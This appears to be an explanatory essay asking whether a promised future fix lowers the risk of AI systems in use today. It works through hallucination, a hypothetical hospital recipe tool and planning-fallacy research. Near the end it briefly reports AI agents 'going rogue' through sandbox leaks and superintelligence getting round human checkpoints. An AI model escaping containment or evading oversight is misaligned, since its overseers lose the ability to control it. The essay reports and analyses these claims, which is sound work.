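# Does the promise of a future technical fix reduce the risk of today's AI systems?

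## What is the argument, and what does it not claim?

People who raise a worry about an AI system already in use often hear that later research will fix the flaw. Sometimes that reply is right, since developers do release better versions. Critics answer that a fix that does not yet exist cannot excuse a problem in a system people use today. The dispute matters to anyone who must decide whether to release, buy, license or withdraw such a system.

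One such exchange took place in June 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took questions in a campus auditorium in New Delhi. Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist there, had worked for years on getting AI systems, including a precursor of ChatGPT, to invent recipes for South Asian dishes. Such systems "hallucinate", meaning they produce fluent but false statements, and one false ingredient can make a meal inedible. Bagler told Altman that hallucinations were perhaps still acceptable in ChatGPT but became a serious problem in a recipe. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...* that Altman expected to get the problem to "a much, much better place" and added, "I think it will take us a year and a half, two years." Bagler had asked about the system he already had, but Altman's answer was about one expected at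 the end of 2024 or in the middle of 2025.

### The terms

To extend Bagler's case, suppose a hospital kitchen plans meals with a recipe tool that occasionally adds an ingredient that doesn't belong in the dish. The hazard is whatever can cause the harm, in this case the tool's tendency to add such ingredients, which a patient may be allergic to. Exposure is the number of people, uses or hours of operation subject to the hazard. It is far higher when four hundred patients eat from the tool's recipes every day than when one taster does in a test kitchen, though the tool and its hazard are the same.

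The maker now announces a corrected version. This is a promised fix, a technical remedy that someone expects or has announced but that nobody has yet built, tested and installed. Interim risk is the harm expected from now until a fix is in place. In the hospital, it is the allergic reactions likely to happen while the kitchen waits. Residual risk is the harm still expected afterwards, from the mistakes the corrected version still makes. An interim measure is a safeguard that lowers the risk while the full repair is under way, such as having a dietitian check every recipe.

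A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use. The hospital's safety case might combine test results from a thousand recipes with the dietitian's checks, and explain why the two together make the food safe for patients on that ward. A safety case for the test kitchen would not be enough for the ward. The burden of proof is the duty to show that a system is safe, or that it is unsafe, in order to get the decision one wants. The hospital carries the burden if it must show that the tool is safe before serving a meal, and a patient's family carries it if the tool stays until they can show that it made someone ill. A promise of repair tends to weigh more when the family carries the burden, because they have to prove their case against a product that the maker says is about to change.

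### The argument step by step

With these terms in hand, the critic's reply comes out as follows.

1. The system is in use now and has a flaw that can harm people.
2. Nobody has yet built, tested and installed a remedy for the flaw.
3. A remedy prevents harm only from the day someone installs it.
4. So the promise of a remedy does not, by itself, lower the harm to be expected before that day.
5. Whoever keeps a system in use owes a justification that holds for the system as it is while people use it.
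6. So the promised fix cannot supply that justification. It has to come from the system's present benefits, its present risks and the interim measures already in force.

The third premise has exceptions, because some harm can be undone. A company that overcharges its customers through a software error can refund them once it finds the error, and a credible promise to do so matters to them today. An allergic reaction can't be undone in this way. The fourth step needs the qualifier "by itself" because a promise can also change what people do. Users may check the output more carefully if they hear that a repair is two years off, but they may stop checking if they hear that it is nearly done, and then the promise raises the risk in the meantime.

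Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise, which is a judgement about what operators owe people and does not follow from any fact about software. A defender of present use can argue that using the system now helps engineers find the remedy, or that withdrawing it would do more harm than the flaw does. If so, the future is relevant to whether present use is justified, and the case for waiting for a fix can be a good one.

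People read the argument in three ways, usually without distinguishing them. On the strong reading, a promise of a future fix counts for nothing. This reading requires a further premise, that promises are never evidence about later harm, which is false because some are. For example, if a company promises a patch that is already in final testing, its customers have some reason to expect less trouble next year.

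The moderate reading stops at step 4. A promise may lower the estimate of later harm, by an amount that depends on how likely and how good the fix is, but it does not change interim risk. Apart from the exceptions just given, this is nearly true by definition, but people easily mistake "they are working on it" for "it is less dangerous now".

The permission reading covers the whole argument, which is that a system must be justified as it is now, whatever it may become. This is a claim about what may stay in use, and a system with a known flaw can still be justified. Bagler was ready to accept hallucinations in ChatGPT. Shane Orlick, the president of Jasper AI, whose software helps marketing firms write pitches, told O'Brien that hallucinations were "an added bonus" because they gave customers ideas they would never have had. The same flaw can be tolerable in an advertising pitch and intolerable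 in a hospital meal, and we can see why without any announcement about the next version.

Evidence is most useful for testing the permission reading. Aviation authorities, spaceflight programmes, nuclear regulators and AI developers have all had to decide whether a promised repair was reason enough to let a system run before the repair was ready, and the results of those decisions are on record. The moderate reading raises the narrower question of how much a promise should change an estimate of later harm. The strong reading is simple to test, because a single kept promise that an outsider could have predicted is enough to refute it.

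### Who has pointed to later solutions, and who has objected

The fullest lists of such replies come from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who doubts that anyone can guarantee control of a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than people. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts about three dozen objections to AI risk into six categories. Several of the objections rely on a later solution. Some say AI will advance slowly enough to leave years for preparation. Others hold that engineers can reprogram a system whose behaviour they dislike, or that the problem is so easy that ordinary research will solve it along the way. Yampolskiy answers the last of these by saying that cybersecurity never gets completely solved either, even with significant effort. The comparison is a fair warning that some risk will remain, but it also gives the objectors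 some support, since banks and hospitals have decent reasons to run imperfect software every day and patch it as faults appear.

In a later, longer survey with the same main title, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) put the assumption that people will correct AI systems as they go under the heading "Crux of Time Illusion", and the belief that the problem will resolve itself under "Giving Up on Even Trying & Large Assumptions of Faith". For both they quote a 2019 interview with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Shah thought that even without a dedicated safety field "people will notice failures and correct them", and that AI systems would probably fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that threatened human extinction. He added the condition that people would learn from the early failures and "not just hack around it and fix it and redeploy it". Ambartsoumean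 and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how it will fail, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. Both positions concern the eventual outcome, and Shah could be right about that even if the risk in the meantime was considerable.

Advocates wrote both surveys. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify objections by the type of mistaken thinking they see in each, and Yampolskiy acknowledges that he would benefit from a flourishing field of AI safety. The surveys show that people do make the reply in print, in various forms, but they don't measure how often, and a catalogue cannot show that the reply is wrong. Most of their examples also concern superintelligence, where both the hazard and the remedy were still in the future when the surveys appeared, whereas the hazard in Bagler's exchange with Altman already existed.

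Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, answered two well-known dismissals of worries about AI in his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would lead people to eliminate the serious risks of AI. Russell replied that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out how things may fail and finding ways to prevent it, so it can't be a reason for those people to keep quiet. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In response, Russell asked readers to imagine an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. He argued that nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody can say in advance how long the work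 will take. In his view, the right time to worry depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long a solution will take.

The point about timing also applies to AI systems already in use, where the problem exists now and will continue until a solution is ready. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly warns against leaving every problem to a future superintelligent AI, because some challenges will arrive before that help does. It acknowledges that waiting for such help makes sense in many other cases.

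Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests had expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast, and had two human coders check the output for thirty speakers. One of their worked comparisons is between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Yampolskiy. LeCun held that gradual development and countermeasures would keep catastrophic risks manageable. For instance, he expected each person to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI system built to manipulate them. The assistant would block manipulation attempts much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, which makes it a promised fix in the sense used above. Yampolskiy's reasoning included the premise that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but get no second chance with existential risks. The two men agreed about the current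 state of the technology and that human extinction is unacceptable. They disagreed about forecasts and causes, chiefly how fast capability arrives and whether failures are recoverable.

New evidence can narrow disagreements of that sort, so the record is worth checking before taking sides, but it will not settle everything. Altman and Bagler could have agreed on every fact about ChatGPT and on the date of the repair, and still disagreed about whether anyone should cook from its recipes in 2023. The fifth step of the critic's argument, about what an operator owes to the people exposed, is an evaluative premise, and such premises often go unstated in conversation. Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, a larger share than for any other type of premise.

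People who build and sell AI systems often give this reply simply as a description of how their industry works. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in July 2023 that he was optimistic that AI models could over time learn to tell fact from fiction. Lenny's Newsletter, a publication for people who build software products, summarises OpenAI's outlook as the view that today's models are "the worst you'll ever use for the rest of your life". The advice that goes with this view is to build for abilities that are just emerging instead of putting much effort into working around current limits. This may be sound advice about capabilities, but it would be a bad rule for safety flaws, because interim safety measures are very often workarounds for current limits. Executives did not always talk this way. Fortune (2023) reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said in April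 2023, a month after the company released its chatbot Bard, that "no one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problems".

Yampolskiy concludes that the burden of proof lies with developers, who must show that their technology is safe when they deploy it and for as long as it operates. This adds a duty to the permission reading. He wants them to show safety regardless of the system's capability, its use or how long it runs, and he admits that this may be as impractical as showing that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone. Few products could meet that standard. The critic's argument requires less, because a safety case only has to show that the risk is acceptable for a given use.

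### What the argument leaves open

The six steps do not imply that the flaw is beyond repair. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made that claim about hallucination. "This isn't fixable," she told O'Brien, because a language model only selects plausible next words and is right only by chance. She added that better tuning would leave errors in more obscure places, where readers are less likely to notice them. If she is right, the residual risk will stay high and the promise is worth less. Even if she is wrong and a perfect fix is certain to arrive in two years, the argument still applies in full until then.

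The argument also takes no side in the dispute over whether talk of future dangers draws attention and money away from present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the case that it does. On this view, talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies' public statements and politicians' bills towards the future, which leaves less effort for the harm AI does today. They found little evidence for this. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Whether or not they are right, someone worried about biased software in 2026 and someone worried about human extinction can both hold that a promised fix does not justify a flawed system.

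Swoboda and colleagues examine another position that is easy to confuse with faith in a promised fix. Its supporters expect that humanity will pass several checkpoints before any AI could threaten it, and can step in at each of them. They rely on a later decision, whereas Altman relied on a later invention. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence arrives, because it could probably get round them. An opportunity to step in is useful only if people will still be able to take it, as a hospital can whenever it wants to stop using a recipe tool.

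The American physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term "technological fix" in the mid-1960s for the use of clever technology to resolve a social problem while people go on behaving much as before. In the older debate about such fixes, critics complain that engineers mistake social problems for technical ones. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), which deals with language models in emergencies, makes that complaint about machine translation and recommends training and employing professional interpreters, particularly where nobody can guarantee that the technology is safe. A promised fix is narrower because it repairs a fault in the technology itself, and one can object to relying on it before it exists without distrusting technical solutions in general. The two debates overlap on the question of what makes a system safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) locates safety in the whole arrangement of people,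 organisations, incentives and surroundings in which developers build and operators run an AI system. If that is right, even a repair that arrives on time and works in the laboratory may leave more risk than its makers expect, for example if a kitchen using the system has dismissed its dietitian in the meantime.

Finally, the conclusion does not require switching the system off. A hospital that accepts every step could rely on measures it already has. It could keep its recipe tool for planning menus and have a cook write the recipes, or keep the tool as it is and have the dietitian check each dish.

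## How much should a promised fix lower an estimate of risk?

A promised fix can prevent only the harm that would have come after its arrival, so an estimate has to treat the time before that date and the time after it separately. Let p be the chance that the fix arrives on the stated date, and e the share of the harm that it then removes. In the simplest case, a fix that misses its date never comes at all, and the sum is

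expected harm = harm before the fix + harm after it × (1 − p × e)

Here "harm after it" means the harm the unrepaired system would do from the stated date onwards. The two factors are multiplied because the fix has to both arrive and work. Neither factor changes the first term, which expresses the fourth step of the critic's argument numerically.

### A worked example

Suppose that several hospitals now use the recipe tool, that it causes ten allergic reactions a month among their patients, and that they mean to keep it for five years. The maker promises a corrected version in twelve months. There is an 80% chance that it arrives then, and it would prevent 90% of the reactions. (These are invented numbers.)

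Without any fix, the hospitals should expect 600 reactions over five years. With the promise, they should still expect 120 in the first year, but the expected number for the other four years falls from 480 to 480 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 134.4, which makes the total 254.4.

The discount should apply only to the months after the corrected version arrives. Applying it to the whole period is an easy mistake, and gives 600 × 0.28, or 168 reactions. That is 86.4 too few, because it treats a repair that is a year away as if it were already here. Each month of waiting adds 7.2 reactions, so if the date slips to month 24, the correct total rises from 254.4 to 340.8.

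If the maker instead keeps selling the tool and use doubles every year, the yearly reactions without a fix are 120, 240, 480, 960 and 1,920, or 3,720 in all.

| Use of the tool | Fix due | Reactions before that date | Expected reactions after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Month 12 | 120 | 134.4 | 254.4 |
| Steady | Month 24 | 240 | 100.8 | 340.8 |
| Doubling each year | Month 12 | 120 | 1,008 | 1,128 |
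| Doubling each year | Month 24 | 360 | 940.8 | 1,300.8 |

With doubling use and a fix due at month 12, nearly 90% of the expected reactions, or 1,008, occur after the due date. Of these, 720 come from the 20% chance that the fix never arrives. The other 288 are reactions that a working fix fails to prevent, which are the residual risk in the strict sense.

Growth also affects whether a more reliable fix is worth a longer wait. Suppose the maker could spend a second year on the repair to raise its chance of success from 80% to 90%. The extra year would raise the total from 254.4 to 308.4 if use were steady, but lower it from 1,128 to 998.4 if use were doubling. Developers therefore have a reason not to rush a repair when their product is spreading fast. But the maker also decides how fast its product spreads, and it would prevent far more reactions by taking on no new hospitals than by spending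 the extra year on the repair.

The simple formula undervalues late fixes, because a fix that misses its date may still arrive. If the fix has a 40% chance of arriving at month 12, a 40% chance of arriving at month 24 and a 20% chance of never arriving, steady use leads to 297.6 expected reactions. That is more than the 254.4 expected under the original promise, but far fewer than 600.

### What has to go right

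The number p is the chance that four conditions all hold. Engineers have to find a way to catch the stray ingredients. The method has to work on real kitchens' requests as well as on the maker's test recipes. Every hospital has to install the new version, including the one that has run an old copy for years. And the new version must not introduce a new hazard, such as dropping the allergy warnings. If each condition has an 80% chance once the ones before it have been met, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The hospitals should then expect 423 reactions with steady use. For the chance of all four to reach 80%, each condition needs a chance of about 95%.

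The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, described the same mistake in construction. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather stays normal. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people's intuitions don't reflect this well. If there are ten independent disturbances, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

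Anyone can misuse this multiplication to make a plan look hopeless, by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a middling chance. The chance given to each later step must assume that the earlier steps succeeded, and a team that has already made its method work in real kitchens will probably get it installed. Some failures are only partial. If a tenth of the hospitals never update, the fix still works in the others, so e falls and p stays the same. A new hazard that causes one reaction a month also leaves p unchanged and lowers e from 0.9 to 0.8. If the new hazard does more harm than the old flaw, e is negative and the promise should raise the estimate of risk.

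How much a promised fix should lower the estimate depends largely on which conditions the maker has already met. With a patch in final testing, the maker has met the first condition and nearly met the second. If nobody knows how to repair the flaw, the first condition is the main uncertainty. Emily Bender claims that hallucination cannot be fixed. If she is right, the chance of meeting the first condition is zero, and a promised fix for hallucination should not lower the estimate, however likely the other three conditions are.

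### An accident that happens once

Expected totals suit harms that recur. They are less useful for an accident that nobody can undo, where what matters is whether it happens at all before the repair. If such accidents occur independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of none in a given period is exp(−rate × time), so the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−rate × time)

Suppose the recipe tool would cause an average of one death every five years across all the hospitals, or 0.2 a year. If the fix arrives on time, in one year, the chance of at least one death before then is 18%. If the fix takes two years, the chance is 33%, and if use also doubles in the second year, it is 45%.

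This formula doesn't include p or e, but they do matter over the longer run. With a fix due after one year and the same odds as before, the chance of at least one death in five years falls from 63% to 32%. That large reduction is a good reason to fund the repair, but the first-year risk is still 18% with or without the promise.

The death rate is hard to estimate from experience. At 0.2 deaths a year, the hospitals would have an 82% chance of no deaths in the first year, so a year without deaths is weak evidence that the tool is safe enough to keep using while the maker works on the fix.

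### Why promised dates tend to be too early

So far p has been a given. In practice it usually comes from the people doing the repair, and there is a good deal of research on how such people forecast. Kahneman and Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for underestimating how long a project will take despite long experience of running late. One of their examples was a 1970 study of engineers who underestimated how long it would take to repair power stations. They argued that wishful thinking explains only part of the error, because people often make it even when it hurts them. They traced it to an "internal approach", in which forecasters build an estimate from the parts of the plan and neglect how long similar projects took. Adding a margin for delay rarely helps enough, since people stay too close to their original estimate.

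Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days. They took 55.5 days on average, excluding four students who still had not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had guessed. The students also predicted how long they would need if "everything went as poorly as it possibly could". Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by their own worst-case date.

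Confidence was also a poor guide to whether people would finish on time. In a second experiment, students named a piece of coursework they meant to complete within the week. They were on average 74% certain of finishing by the date they gave, but only 37% did. When Buehler and colleagues had another group think aloud while predicting, 71% of the thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% were about future obstacles and 1% were about past problems.

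Later experiments point the same way, though some of the effects are smaller. In *Backward planning*, adults recruited online predicted that they would finish a project of their own 3.0 days before its deadline, but finished 1.8 days before it. The gap almost disappeared among those who planned backwards from the deadline. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, found in two studies with 322 participants that people knew they tended to finish late, but this did not make their predictions less optimistic. In one of the studies, reading an article about the planning fallacy led people to predict later finishes for others but not for themselves. This suggests that telling a developer about the bias may not lead it to correct its own dates.

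*From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012) reviewed research on time forecasts and found more underestimates than overestimates in engineering and management studies, but not in psychology studies. It also pointed out that many studies fail to separate forecasts of the hours a job will take from forecasts of the date it will be done. Interim risk depends on the completion date, and a repair that needs only forty hours of work can still wait months for someone to start it.

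The natural way to correct an optimistic forecast is to start from the record of similar projects. Kahneman and Tversky recommended an estimate between the average for such projects and the forecaster's own figure, and closer to the average when the outcome is harder to predict. If comparable repairs took 24 months on average and the maker says 12, a hospital that gives the maker's figure a weight of 30% would plan for about 20 months. Friesdorf tested a related method, in which people list similar past projects and adjust their prediction to match, and it reduced optimism in three of four studies. In experiments by Buehler and colleagues, recalling the past was not enough by itself. Students also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and describe how that might happen. They then predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, but their individual errors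 were as large as before because some predictions were now too late. The method should therefore improve an estimate covering many promised repairs more than a prediction about one.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. A student knows that people can finish essays, but someone who promises to repair a flaw with no known remedy doesn't know that a repair is possible. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with few or no relevant past cases, and some AI repairs may be similar. They suggested that changing the question can sometimes help. For example, it may be hard to compare two products' development costs but easy to compare how far each went over budget. Similarly, a buyer who can't judge when a particular flaw will be repaired can still ask how late the developer's last ten announced repairs were. If the recipe tool's repair overran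 by the same proportion as the students' theses, it would take nearly 20 months instead of 12, and the expected reactions with steady use would rise from 254 to about 310.

People seem more likely to meet deadlines set by others than dates they predict themselves. Among the students in the second experiment whose coursework had an external deadline, 81% met the deadline and only 39% met their own earlier prediction. Teachers set those deadlines for work that students could do, so the result is weak evidence about unsolved problems. It does suggest that an enforced deadline is more reliable than a forecast. Aviation regulators enforce such deadlines when they limit how long an aircraft may fly with a known fault.

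### The cost of ignoring a promise

Someone who has seen many promised fixes miss their due dates may decide to give such promises no weight, which is the strong reading of the critic's argument. In the example with steady use, that means expecting 600 reactions when the right figure is 254.4. The error of 345.6 is four times the error from discounting the whole period. In general, discounting the whole period understates the harm by p × e × the harm before the fix, while ignoring the promise overstates it by p × e × the harm after the fix. Ignoring the promise is therefore the bigger mistake whenever more of the harm falls after the due date than before it.

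The experiments do not support ignoring a promised fix either. The thesis students' predicted dates were far too early, but students who predicted later dates tended to finish later (the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77). Outsiders can also be too pessimistic. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other people would finish a task, the observers overestimated how long they would take.

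How much the promise matters depends on the period a decision covers. A health authority planning for five years should count it. If the hospitals are deciding only whether to use the tool for the next twelve months, they should expect 120 reactions between them, and the promise doesn't change that estimate. They then have to weigh this expected harm against the tool's benefits and any option value (the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known), neither of which the formula includes.

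The forecast will be too low if the maker renews the promise every year. Each January, the corrected version is still twelve months away and the forecast for the next five years is a tolerable 254 reactions, but after five such years the hospitals have counted 600. Hospitals can correct for this by revising p each time the maker keeps or misses a date. Suppose a hospital thinks it equally likely that the maker keeps 80% of its dates or only 20%, so its p starts at 0.5. By Bayes' rule, one missed date lowers p to 0.32 and a second lowers it to about 0.24, while keeping the first date would have raised it to 0.68.

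## When is it reasonable to wait for a fix?

A hospital that knows how much harm to expect with and without a promised fix still has to decide what to do this year. There is a serious case for using the system now and waiting for the fix, based on three arguments. The first is that engineers will know more next year, so the same repair will cost less and is more likely to be the right one. The second is that many faults appear only when people use a system, so anyone who insists on fixing them beforehand may never discover them. The third is that people go without the system's benefits while they wait for proof that it is safe.

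### Two kinds of waiting

"Waiting for a fix" can mean two things, which have opposite effects on interim risk. The maker of the recipe tool can put off the repair while hospitals keep using the tool, which leaves patients exposed for longer. Or a hospital can stop using the tool until someone has repaired it, which ends its patients' exposure but also any good the tool was doing.

A reason to delay a repair is often not a reason to use the system before it is repaired. If people expect to understand a problem much better in a year, the maker may decide to schedule the repair for next year, and a hospital may decide to wait until then to buy the tool. That expectation gives nobody a reason to serve meals planned by the tool this year. In many real cases the system runs while the work goes on, and the dispute is about how fast the work should go and how many people should use the system in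 the meantime.

### Is the work cheaper later?

The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when an hour of work against a distant danger does the most good. One reason to work later is what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may later find that AI was not the main danger, that policy mattered more than research, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

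Ord also gave reasons to start early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it comes, and so does training. An hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to go through a long series of stages in sequence, so adding researchers in the final year can't make up for lost time. Ord was least sure of this last reason, because the business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most. He advised choosing a direction and building up general resources first, and leaving most of the specific technical work for later decades. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible.

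This is good advice for a danger that is decades away. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert saw a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. Twelve of those years have passed. Nearsightedness also matters little when people can already see the flaw, and Ganesh Bagler knew exactly what was wrong with his recipes.

The other difference is that no superintelligent machine existed to harm anyone while Ord's researchers waited. When a system is already in use, the saving from waiting has to be larger than the harm done in the meantime. Suppose repairing the recipe tool would cost 10 if the maker began today and 4 if it waited a year for better methods, and that the flaw does harm worth 1 a month. Waiting saves 6 but allows harm worth 12. The delay may look better to the maker because it gets the saving while the patients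 bear the harm. If the hospitals stop using the tool for that year, the flaw does no harm, and waiting is worthwhile as long as they lose less than 6 by doing without it.

In 2019 AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, interviewed five researchers who were fairly optimistic about safety. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, found that their optimism often came from expecting AI to develop gradually, with people fixing problems as they found them. The economist Robin Hanson went furthest, arguing in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was the wrong time for a large effort because people would know more later, the resources had other uses, and concrete signs of trouble would appear before it was too late. According to Rohin Shah's newsletter summary of the interviews, Hanson did want perhaps a hundred people to watch the problem,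 but he thought most effort would be wasted until the problem became clear or researchers had a concrete design to work on. Today's language models are concrete designs that people use every day, so Hanson's argument no longer supports postponing work on their flaws, whatever it implies about systems that haven't been built.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, complained that people who call a safety problem unsolved forget that "we only need to solve that problem" when far better AI techniques are available. This is the argument for waiting most specific to AI, but Gleave gave it only 10% of the weight among his reasons for optimism. He also favoured doing more safety work immediately. He estimated a 60–70% chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm without extra effort, and guessed that the effort would most likely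 reduce this to 30–40%.

Paul Christiano's rule of thumb is that researchers usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible. Early failures are therefore weak evidence of how hard such a problem is, which gives some support to waiting. Shah agreed about clean problems but doubted that AI risk is one, since nobody can state it without vague phrases such as "trying to do something". The same doubt applies to many flaws in present systems whose makers can't define a correct output exactly.

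AI Impacts chose these people for their optimism, so the interviews show the reasons for optimism but not how many experts share them. The interviews do identify evidence that would settle part of the argument. Shah's optimism assumed that people would learn from early failures, whereas pessimists expected patches that would stop working once systems grew more powerful. A reader commenting on his newsletter agreed with the pessimists and described a culture of "apply random fixes until something looks like it works". Bergal suggested looking at how technology firms had corrected software faults when doing so cost them profit, and both Shah and Christiano said that evidence about how institutions handle such problems could change their minds.

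### Do faults show only in use?

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He attacked the rule that nobody may try anything without first proving it harmless, which he called trial without error. People who follow that rule never find out which dangers are real, and they lose the safety that new things bring. He preferred coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them, which he called resilience, to preventing them in advance, which he called anticipation. But he thought anticipation was right where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. By that standard, the dietitian's check is the right response to the recipe tool's stray ingredients, since everyone already knows how to do it, and trial and error is for faults that nobody has found yet.

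David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee what needs changing, which supports those who want to learn from use. The reply to them is that by the time the harm is plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A hospital may discover the recipe tool's worst fault only after three years, and by then it may have no dietitian and no menus of its own. Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct by moving in small steps and choosing designs that people can alter cheaply.

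*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives examples of faults that testing missed. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed very accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the inputs it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so it was in effect partly predicting cases that doctors had already begun to treat. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers had not expected anyone to exchange more than a handful of messages with it.

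These cases show that laboratory tests are not enough, but not that patients have to bear the risk of finding what the tests miss. A hospital can run a sepsis tool in the background for six months, hide its warnings from doctors, and compare them with what happened to the patients. That would have exposed the missed cases without affecting anyone's treatment. This method helps less with a system that changes how people behave, such as a chatbot, because its faults may appear only when someone responds to it.

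Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a slower way of learning from use. Developers of self-driving cars improved their software, drove in somewhat more realistic conditions, collected better data and improved the software again. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much they could expand each round. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, completed a similar loop in hours. For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the overall approach, as Wildavsky did. Their example suggests that resilience works best when people's exposure to a system grows only as fast as the evidence about its safety.

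Yann LeCun has made the same case by comparing AI to jet engines. BANG Showbiz's *'Godfather of AI' plays down fears over technology's treat to humanity* reported in June 2023 that he likened worries about human-level AI to asking someone in 1930, before turbojets existed, how to make one safe. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering. TIME's editors inserted a note that this trial and error had caused thousands of passenger deaths.

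LeCun's comparison of AI to early jets is a weaker defence of releasing a flawed system than it sounds. He is surely right that nobody could have written the safety manual for jets in 1930, but he also told TIME that it would be stupid to build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests and put a thousand people on board. Gleave, who used the same comparison, pointed out that early aircraft had accidents even though aeronautical engineers cared a great deal about reliability, and he didn't see the same care among AI researchers.

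LeCun still holds this view. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that developing AI is safer than building jets, given suitable safety standards (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"*). Earlier that month, he had attributed incidents of AI agents going rogue to leaks in their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). If he is right, the agents themselves may be less alarming than they looked. But the jet comparison depends on engineers being able to test an engine without hurting anyone, and leaky sandboxes would mean that AI agents lacked a similarly safe place to be tested.

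### Errors that allow no second try

Trial and error works only if some people survive the error, notice it and can still change the system. After an aircraft crash kills those on board, investigators study the wreckage and airlines alter the remaining aircraft. Nobody could do the same after an error that killed everyone, and Roman Yampolskiy used this difference to distinguish existential risks from cybersecurity failures.

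Optimists mostly answer that smaller failures will come first. Shah estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without extra work by people concerned with the long-term future. That estimate depended on gradual progress. If AI improved in a sudden jump, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though with far less confidence than in his other estimates. People who agree that trial and error is valuable in general can therefore disagree about whether it will be possible with AI, because some expect gradual progress and others expect a jump.

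Engineers can also draw the wrong lesson from small failures. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, expect trial and error to produce only solutions that appear to work, as Shah describes their view. A fix that removes every visible fault from one model may fail on a more capable successor. This matters little if engineers have time to adjust the fix, but it could be disastrous if they don't.

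For most flaws in present systems, this reply has less force for society as a whole, because society can survive any single error. It still applies to the person harmed. A patient who dies of an allergic reaction gets no second try, even if the hospital learns from the death. Because society can learn from errors that their victims can't recover from, we have to ask whether waiting for a fix is fair to those victims, as well as how much total harm is done.

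### What does delay cost?

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the argument from lost benefits to existential risk. A superintelligent AI could reduce most other threats to humanity, so delaying it would leave people exposed for longer to dangers such as those from synthetic biology. Whether delay lowers the total risk depends on how large the risk from AI is compared with all the others together. Suppose, for example, that the other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and a safe superintelligence would remove them. Ten years of delay would then add about one percentage point of risk. The delay would still lower the total risk if ten more years of safety work cut the risk from AI from 10% to 8%, but not if they cut it only to 9.5%.

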